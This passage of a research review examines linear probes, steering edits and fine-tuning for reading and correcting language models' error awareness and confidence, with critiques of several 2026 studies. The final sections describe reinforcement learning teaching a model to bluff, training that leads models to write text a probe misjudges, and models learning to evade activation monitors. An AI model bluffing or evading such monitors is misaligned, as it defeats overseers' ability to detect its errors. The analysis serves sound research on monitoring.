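Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) started with a stronger signal in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had nine models solve competition mathematics problems step by step and trained a probe on the last hidden state of each solution to predict errors. They chose the layer by cross-validation on 100 problems and tested five of the models on 200 new ones.

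| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 39% | 0.936 | not given |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65% | 0.762 | not given |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 53% | 0.956 | not given |
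| Qwen2.5 72B | 33% | 0.977 | not given |

The paper's headline figure of 0.95 comes from the 3B model, which has the best result on new problems. The smallest model's fall from 0.918 to 0.724 shows that the cross-validated figures can be too high. The 3B model's stated confidence was almost useless by comparison, averaging 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones on a scale of 1 to 5.

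Much of the probe's success may come from recognising hard problems. Yuan and colleagues also compared scores for right and wrong attempts at the same problem in four models. The averages differed by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.69.

They then tried four ways to use the signal, with the 3B and 7B Qwen models:

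1. They subtracted the probe's error direction from the hidden states as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by up to 3 percentage points in the 3B model and 4 in the 7B model, but the strongest edit lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6.
2. They sampled up to 12 solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 samples, this gave 62% and 70% accuracy, while a majority vote gave 75% in both models.
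3. They asked the model to review its solution. Doing this every time lowered accuracy by 3 points, and doing it only after actual errors raised it by 1.
4. They edited hidden states on problems that a model had solved in some attempts but not in others.

The second and third of these don't edit hidden states. The second tests whether the probe can choose among attempts at one problem, and it performs weakly, as the within-problem comparison would suggest. The third tests whether the model can fix an error once someone has pointed it out.

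The fourth is the one that Yuan and colleagues consider the strongest test of causation. These are the accuracies:

| Edit | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace the state with one from a correct attempt | 35% | 33% |
| Mix in 30% of the state from a correct attempt | 52% | 20% |
| Mix in 50% | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, strength 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, strength 2 | 61% | 47% |

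They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The 7B results fit this conclusion badly, because subtracting the error direction, the edit aimed most directly at the signal, raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. The paper doesn't give the number of problems, but all the 7B percentages are consistent with a set of 15. If there were 15, correct solutions rose from five to seven, which could easily be chance. The test is too small to show whether the direction affects the answer.

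The collapse after mixing is also inconclusive, because a hidden state from another attempt contains that attempt's numbers, wording and position in the argument as well as any signal of correctness. In both models, an equal mix of two states did more damage than a complete replacement, which suggests that the later layers couldn't process the mixture properly.

### Missed emergencies in clinical triage

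*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision with only two outcomes. In 144 of its 400 cases, a patient faced a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of these and missed 79. A linear probe on the model's hidden states distinguished hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

The researchers describe the difference between this AUROC and the model's 45% detection rate as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. But subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC has no clear meaning, because only the detection rate depends on a threshold. The detection rate also came from a program that searched the model's free-text replies for keywords. A better version of the program raised the rate to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 supposed misses may have been detections.

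The probe's task was also easier than its score suggests. A physician wrote half of the cases and the other half were real patient messages, but 132 of the 144 hazards were in the physician's half. A detector that could tell only which half a case came from would have an AUROC of 0.83.

Basu and colleagues tried to correct the misses with four methods, one of them on Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts. These are the best results for each method, with controls where available:

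| Edit | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

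Editing the hazard concepts in Steerling worked no better than editing random ones. The best hazard edit switched those concepts off, so the corrections are hard to attribute to the model's knowledge of hazards. Neither the autoencoder edit nor its random control changed anything. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. Alternatively, the edit may have been too small to matter, since it set only 20 features when about 1,455 were active at each token.

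The two directions that helped are almost the same edit, since each is the average hidden state for hits minus the average for misses, taken one layer apart. At strength 1, neither produced a net gain, and a random direction did about as well. At strength 5, the layer 23 direction had a net gain of 10 cases, while the random direction had a net loss of 6. So the direction probably does affect the decision, and the title's claim that such methods "cannot correct" errors is too strong. But the researchers computed the directions from the same cases they used to test them, and the comparison covers only hazards. An edit that made the model call more cases urgent would correct misses but might also cause false alarms among the 256 benign cases.

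### A small reduction in errors

The best evidence that steering can make free-form answers more accurate comes from Cho and colleagues. They trained a probe on 200 TruthfulQA questions and added its direction at every token while Qwen2 7B answered the other 617. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and 52% with the strongest push towards "correct". The paper's figure of 9.1 percentage points is the difference between the two extremes, but steering towards "correct" lowered the error rate by only about 4 points compared with no steering.

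Random and perpendicular control directions changed this model's error rate by less than 1 point from one extreme to the other. Across six models, the learned direction had an effect of 2.8 to 10.0 points. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the learned direction reduced errors by 2.8 points, while a perpendicular direction increased them by 4.5.

The scoring is a larger problem. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the dataset's correct answers than with its incorrect ones. Since TruthfulQA's correct answers are likely to sound cautious, making the model sound more cautious could increase the overlap without making its answers more accurate. In a separate test on 300 questions, Cho and colleagues found that keyword overlap and a language-model judge agreed poorly about which answers were correct.

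Their other two tests don't measure the model's answers. After they erased one direction from stored hidden states, new classifiers performed at chance, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.51 in five models. This shows only that linear classifiers depend on the direction, though the researchers describe it as necessary. A different erasure method, which removed 32 directions one after another, still left an AUROC of 0.75 for Qwen2 7B.

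The second test, distributed alignment search, looks for the smallest set of directions that reverses a prediction when their values are swapped between a right and a wrong answer. Performance peaked at one to five dimensions. The prediction came from a classifier trained on stored states, so the result bounds how many dimensions that classifier needs, not how many the model uses to answer. Even for the classifier, the extra dimensions hardly matter. For Qwen2 7B, the AUROC was 0.909 with one dimension and 0.916 with three.

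### Why ratings are easier to move than answers

These experiments fit the view that edits change stated confidence more reliably than correctness, but stated confidence is also easier to change. Every question uses the same rating scale, so one direction can favour "90" over "20" whatever the subject. No single direction at the output favours the correct answer to every question. If we ignore normalisation, adding a vector v to the final hidden state changes each token's logit by u·v, where u is the output matrix's row for that token. This change is the same for every question, so a vector that favours "Canberra" over "Sydney" corrects the answer about Australia's capital but doesn't help with a question about the largest lake in Sweden.

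An edit in an earlier layer could avoid this problem if later layers responded by retrieving the right answer to each question. The model would need to have the answer already, along with a general mechanism for retrieving it. The small effect that Cho and colleagues found is consistent with such a mechanism, but the scoring does not rule out other explanations.

Triage lies in between, because steering along a single direction can push every case towards "urgent". This can correct missed urgent cases by moving the decision threshold, much as Villuri and colleagues did when they adjusted the cut-off between YES and NO. That may be why steering worked better on triage than on trivia questions.

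The studies also differ in models, layers and edit strengths, and none of them measured how one edit affected both the answer and the rating. A fairer comparison would involve steering a model while it answers, having it rate its answer, and recording how often the edit changed the answer, the rating or both.

### What a failed edit can show

An edit can have no effect even when the model uses the edited information, for example because the same information is also stored elsewhere. Suppose two entries of a hidden state both hold the model's confidence, and later layers use whichever is larger. If both are 3, setting either one to 0 leaves the result at 3, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. Gemma's long prompt and Magistral's written reasoning seem to be real cases of this redundancy, since edits to a single route or position had no effect even though other experiments showed that the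 line break mattered.

Redundancy also makes the result for the entropy axis in Pythia 410M harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues removed the axis from the value vectors at five layers at once. The correlation between position on the axis and the entropy of the model's predictions fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the predictions' distance from the exact Bayesian ones changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions slightly improved the predictions. These results are good evidence that the model doesn't depend on that one axis. But the correlation was only 0.27 to begin with, so most of the information about uncertainty was probably elsewhere and unaffected by the edit.

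The opposite problem arises when an edit creates a hidden state that the model never produces by itself. The output may then change or become incoherent for reasons unrelated to the signal under study, as probably happened when Yuan and colleagues mixed two hidden states. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this and found that their edits moved the hidden states no further than they naturally differ between questions.

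The effect of an edit also depends on which token is edited. In Gemma, moving an edit from the line break to the next token eliminated its effect. Roy and colleagues edited only the last prompt token, while Cho and colleagues steered at every token, which may be one reason only Cho and colleagues saw any improvement.

A failed edit is more informative when the same edit works somewhere else. Kumaran and colleagues found that edits at the line break changed the ratings, while edits at the colon before the answer had no effect on the same questions. Their edits were therefore strong enough to reveal an influence of that size. The model may still copy information from the colon to later tokens before it rates the answer, in which case editing it at the colon would come too late.

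## How do architecture and training change what can be read?

Training changes a model's weights, and with them the hidden states that probes read, whereas steering and ablation change the model only while it runs. A readout on a frozen model can use only the information that training left in those states, so two models that predict text equally well may differ in how much a probe can read from them. Developers can also train a model to express its confidence better, but this affects which readouts they can trust afterwards.

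### Where the gradient stops

To train a probe, researchers compute how the loss would change with each of the probe's weights (the gradient) and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a linear probe with score p, label y and cross-entropy loss, the gradients are

for the probe's weights: (p − y)h

for the hidden state: (p − y)w

When the model is frozen, training updates only the probe's weights, so the hidden states stay the same. In joint training, the gradient also passes back through the model's layers and updates the weights that produce the hidden states.

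Suppose a correct answer has the hidden state (0, 1), a wrong one has (0, −1), and the probe starts with w = (1, 0) and b = 0. Both answers score 0.5. A training step of size 1 changes w to (1, 1), so the probe begins to use the second entry, where the answers already differed. If the same step also updates the hidden states, they become (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), and the first entry, which was 0 for both answers, now separates them too. A real model can't move each state independently because all its answers depend on the same weights, but training the model and probe together can still add information to the hidden states, as it may have done for Kadavath and colleagues' value head.

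Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of joint training with fewer trainable parameters. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a trained correction BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. A rank-16 correction to a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix has about 115,000 trainable parameters instead of 12.8 million. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* compares linear probes on frozen models with probes trained alongside LoRA corrections. In one test on long answers, LoRA raised the AUROC from 0.854 to 0.894 for one model and from 0.867 to 0.905 for another. This makes the detector more useful, but the training may have added some of the information it reads.

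### Loss that confidence doesn't predict

Ordinary training can also leave a model with less information that a probe can read. In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how much information linear probes add beyond output confidence in frozen models of different designs. The probes predict the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, where loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

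To remove the part of the loss that confidence already explains, Carmichael first fits a regression that predicts the loss from the largest next-token probability and the length of the hidden state. A token gets the label 1 if its loss is higher than predicted and 0 otherwise. Suppose the largest probability is 0.6 at two places in a text, and the regression predicts a loss of 1.5 at both. If the text continues with the most probable token, the loss is 0.51 and the label is 0. If it continues with a token that had a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.00 and the label is 1. Because the largest probability is the same in both cases, the probe has to use other information to distinguish them.

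The probe's result is a partial correlation, which measures how well the rankings of two quantities agree after removing what each shares with the controls. With a single control c, the partial correlation between the probe's score s and the loss l is

(r_sl − r_sc · r_lc) / √[(1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_lc²)]

where each r is an ordinary correlation between rankings. If the score and the loss have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence, the partial correlation is 0.22. If those two correlations are −0.7 instead, it is only 0.02. A probe can therefore predict loss fairly well while adding almost nothing to confidence.

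| What the correlation controls for | GPT-2 124M | Qwen2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Largest probability and length of hidden state | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| The same, plus next-token entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

On GPT-2, the two standard controls lower the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, they remove an average of 60.3% of it, so most of what these probes find is already available from the token probabilities. Controlling for entropy removes even more. For Qwen2.5 7B, it leaves a correlation of 0.103, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection under the standard controls. So whether a model seems to have a signal beyond its outputs depends on which output scores the researcher controls for.

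A stricter test also controls for the predictions of a small network trained to predict the loss from the last layer's hidden state. At layer 8 of GPT-2, this lowered the partial correlation from 0.288 to 0.140, so the middle layer seems to hold some information that the small network couldn't recover from the last layer. Few studies of hidden knowledge include a trained baseline like this.

### A signal that fades during training

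Carmichael compared designs using *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite of models trained on the same text in the same order. The suite has models in eight sizes, with 154 saved checkpoints for each model. It also includes a second set trained on a copy of the text with near-duplicates removed ("deduplicated" below). The last column adds the control for the network trained on the last layer.

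| Pythia model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Partial correlation | With last-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, deduplicated | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
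| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three models with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, and the others score at least 0.208. Neither trying other layers nor using more flexible probes closed the gap.

Carmichael then repeated the measurement at ten checkpoints of the 1B and 1.4B models, whose hidden states are equally long. Seven of them are shown here:

| Training step | 1B | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
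| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

Both models have the signal early and lose much of it by step 16,000, but only the 1B model has a strong signal at the end of training. The 1.4B model still predicts text better, with a final perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 18.4, compared with 20.6 for the 1B model. Carmichael concludes that training erased the signal in the 1.4B model.

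"Erased" is too strong a word, because the signal returned to 0.214 at step 64,000. If training had stopped there, the 1.4B model would have scored higher than the finished 2.8B model. The early signal may also differ from the later one. At step 256, both models had a perplexity above 1,400 and could predict little beyond common words, so the probe may have detected only where rare words tend to follow.

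A low partial correlation isn't necessarily a defect either. If the later layers put everything the model has computed about its likely loss into the output probabilities, a probe can't add anything to them. Comparing how well the two models' output probabilities predict loss would help distinguish this case from one where information is missing.

### Is architecture the cause?

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title comes from very few training runs. Carmichael fitted each probe from seven random starting points, but Biderman and colleagues trained each model only once. The spread of 0.001 for the 410M model shows that the score barely depends on the probe's starting point, but not that a second model of the same design would also score 0.105.

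van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released nine more training runs of the 410M model that could test this. Two of the resulting ten runs had sudden spikes in loss and unusual accuracy, so a single run can mislead. But probes for grammar, sentiment and topic gave similar results across runs, which makes it more plausible that the weak signal would recur.

Even if it does, the cause could be the number of layers, the number of heads or the combination of the two, because no other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads. Carmichael describes the 1B and 1.4B models as differing only in configuration, but Biderman and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.0003 for the 1B model and 0.0002 for the 1.4B model. The learning rate alone can't explain the result, since the 410M model also used 0.0003 and has a weak signal.

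Carmichael reports a p-value of 0.036 because, among the 28 possible pairs of the eight model sizes, the 410M and 1.4B models have the largest gap from the rest. But the two lowest-scoring models would always get this p-value if someone chose them after seeing the results. A more informative measure is the probability that the two lowest-scoring models would share both a layer count and a head count by chance. This is about 7%, since only two of the 28 pairs do (410M with 1.4B, and 2.8B with 6.9B).

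Results from other model families show that architecture alone can't determine the signal. GPT-2 Medium has the same number of layers, number of heads, and hidden size as Pythia 410M, but it scores 0.290. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also match each other on these dimensions, but they score 0.313 and 0.093. Carmichael acknowledges that the training recipe changes which designs lose the signal. The title therefore overstates the Pythia results, which show only that models of one shape ended up with a weak signal under one recipe.

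A failed probe may also have missed a readable signal. For Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained on general web text scored −0.029 on that text, while one trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191 on the same web text. The signal was linearly readable, but the probe trained on the noisier text missed it.

### One error in eight

Token loss measures how poorly a model predicted the next token, not whether its answer is wrong. After "The capital of Australia is", a text might continue with "Canberra" or "located", and a model can have a high loss on either without being wrong about the capital. Carmichael's test of error detection on ordinary text counts any token with above-median loss as an "error", so half of all tokens are errors by definition.

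A more practical test applied the Wikipedia-trained probes to three models' answers on reading comprehension, medicine and common misconceptions. The probe and output confidence each flagged 20% of the answers. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, the errors that only the probe flagged made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors.

Random flags would also catch some errors that confidence misses. If confidence catches 35% of errors, flagging 20% of cases at random catches a fifth of the remaining 65%, or 13% of all errors. Carmichael calculates the same 13% for random flags on GPT-2's token errors, compared with 14.9% for the probe.

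The question-answering tests have no such comparison, but one can be estimated for the best result, 13.4% on medical questions with Qwen2.5 7B. The model got 40% of these questions wrong, and confidence flagged 20% of its answers. Those flags could catch at most half of the errors, and would catch at least a fifth if they were no worse than random. Randomly flagging 20% of answers would then catch a fifth of the errors that confidence missed, or 10% to 16% of all errors. The probe's 13.4% falls within that range, so it may be no better than chance.

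The probes performed close to chance on confident false answers to the misconception questions, with AUROCs of 0.499 to 0.568. Cho and colleagues got far better results on the same dataset, but they trained their probes on answers labeled correct or incorrect and gave the models prewritten answers.

### Training stated confidence to match a probe

Developers can also change a model deliberately so that it states what a probe can read. Cacioli (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, tried this with eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Linear probes separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of them, while the models' stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99%. The method has three steps:

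1. Train a linear probe on the model's hidden states to predict whether its answers are correct.
2. Use the probe's score for each training answer as the confidence the model should state.
3. Train LoRA corrections that make the model state it.

The corrections apply to the feed-forward networks and to two of the four kinds of attention matrix. The output matrix stays unchanged.

In models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right from wrong answers, so it sometimes beat the probe. Llama 8B averaged an AUROC of 0.836 over six training runs. At 70 billion parameters, Cacioli needed two stages of training and closed only 66% of the gap. To get that result, Cacioli also had to read the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens instead of the number the model wrote.

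The calibration error reached 0.042 only after Platt scaling, so it doesn't show how well fine-tuning alone calibrates the model. The method needs separate sets of marked answers for the probe and for Platt scaling, as well as a fine-tuning run for each model. Cacioli reports that 83% of answers stayed the same, but this refers to a later patching experiment and doesn't measure the side effects of fine-tuning. Measuring any loss of accuracy would require comparing the model's answers before and after fine-tuning.

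Cacioli interprets the original overconfidence as a routing problem: the model has information about correctness, but it doesn't reach the token where the model outputs its confidence. Patching hidden states at that token moved confidence both up and down, which supports this interpretation. But the fine-tuned model could also have learned a new way to estimate correctness, since the probe's scores contain information from the answer key. Results above 100% suggest that the model does more than reproduce the probe's score.

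The probe's contribution is also unclear, because developers can train the model directly on the marked answers without a probe. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this with a Brier-type penalty on the probabilities of confidence tokens such as "80%". If 70% of similar answers are right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model does best by stating the true success rate. Running both methods on the same models and labels would show whether the probe helps.

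*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) illustrates how much the training targets matter. Its targets reflect how consistently Gemma 3 4B gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. The planned experiment failed because the training set left out questions where the most common answer was wrong, so the targets hardly varied. Adding 893 such questions made the method work, although the researchers added them only after seeing the failure. They also trained a control model on the same targets shuffled among the questions, which helps show whether a model has learned which answers deserve confidence or just a more modest range of numbers.

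### Building uncertainty into the computation

A more radical option is to design a model whose internal computation is random. In an ordinary feed-forward network, the same input always gives the same activation. Ruffenach (2026), in *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling*, replaced these units with ones that compute a mean μ and a spread σ, then draw

z = μ + σε

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The unit turns z into its activation. Training minimises the usual next-token loss plus a penalty that keeps each unit's distribution close to a learned expectation, and another that keeps its activity within a useful range.

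Running the model several times on the same text gives different predictions because its activations are random. Their mutual information, the epistemic term from the Bayesian treatment, measures how much they disagree, though in that treatment the differences come from different weights. If one run gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the mutual information is 0.37 nats.

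Ruffenach trained small versions of both designs on about 20,000 writing prompts and stories:

| | Ordinary units | Variational units |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 119.0 | 105.3 |
| Next-token accuracy | 22.6% | 24.0% |
| Calibration error | 0.035 | 0.051 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.136 |

The variational model predicted text better but had worse calibration. In a smaller comparison with 2,000 examples, it was better on both. The ordinary model began to overfit after the third of five passes through the data. Random noise often reduces overfitting, so the better predictions may have little to do with representing uncertainty.

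Mutual information above zero shows only that the noise affects the output, because the ordinary model gives identical predictions on repeated runs and so its mutual information is zero by construction. Ruffenach calls it a genuine epistemic signal, but the useful test would be whether it rises on errors or unfamiliar text. Nearly all the variational activity was in the first of three layers, so the uncertainty was hardly spread through the computation.

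### When the readout becomes part of training

Once developers train a model on a readout, that readout is no longer an independent check. Suppose a probe's score is σ(h₁), where h₁ is the first entry of the hidden state. A wrong answer with hidden state (−2, −1) scores 0.12. Training that rewards high scores could move the state to (2, −1), which scores 0.88, while the answer stays wrong. A new probe might still detect the mistake from the second entry.

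Developers already use probes as rewards. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes reinforcement learning to reduce false statements, with a probe's score as part of the reward. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe to discourage reasoning steps that are only for show. As a partial safeguard, the probe reads the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the trained model's text. Training therefore can't change how the probe scores a given text, but it can still teach the model to write text that the probe misjudges. The paper's main measure of success comes from the same probe, so an improvement on that measure doesn't establish that the reasoning became more faithful.

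Editing a model while it runs can also change the hidden states a probe reads. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) uses a probe to decide when to intervene and edits only later layers, because editing earlier ones would change the probe's input. Fine-tuning only the layers after the one a probe reads would likewise preserve its input for any given text.

Training can make an existing probe misleading even when the probe plays no part in the reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses a probe to distinguish problems whose answers a model can derive from problems whose answers it can't. In ten runs, reinforcement learning taught the model to bluff. The original probe then gave underivable problems average scores between 2 and 13, and since any score above 0 counts as "derivable", its classifications had become unreliable. But derivable problems averaged 22 to 27 and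 the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so the information had survived and only the cut-off was wrong.

A fresh probe, trained on the new model's hidden states and newly marked answers, can show what is readable after training. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* examines the prediction that training Llama 3.1 8B to report its confidence makes its self-evaluation easier to read with a linear probe. But a fresh probe isn't a complete safeguard. Carmichael cites a 2025 paper by McGuinness and colleagues in which models learned to evade activation monitors they had not encountered in training.

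Researchers therefore also need behavioural tests, such as comparing the new model's stated confidence with whether its answers are correct on unfamiliar tasks. Cacioli did this with two further sets of factual questions and found AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834. These results are independent evidence because they depend on whether the answers were right. Agreement between the model's stated confidence and the original probe would not be independent evidence, because the training was designed to produce it.
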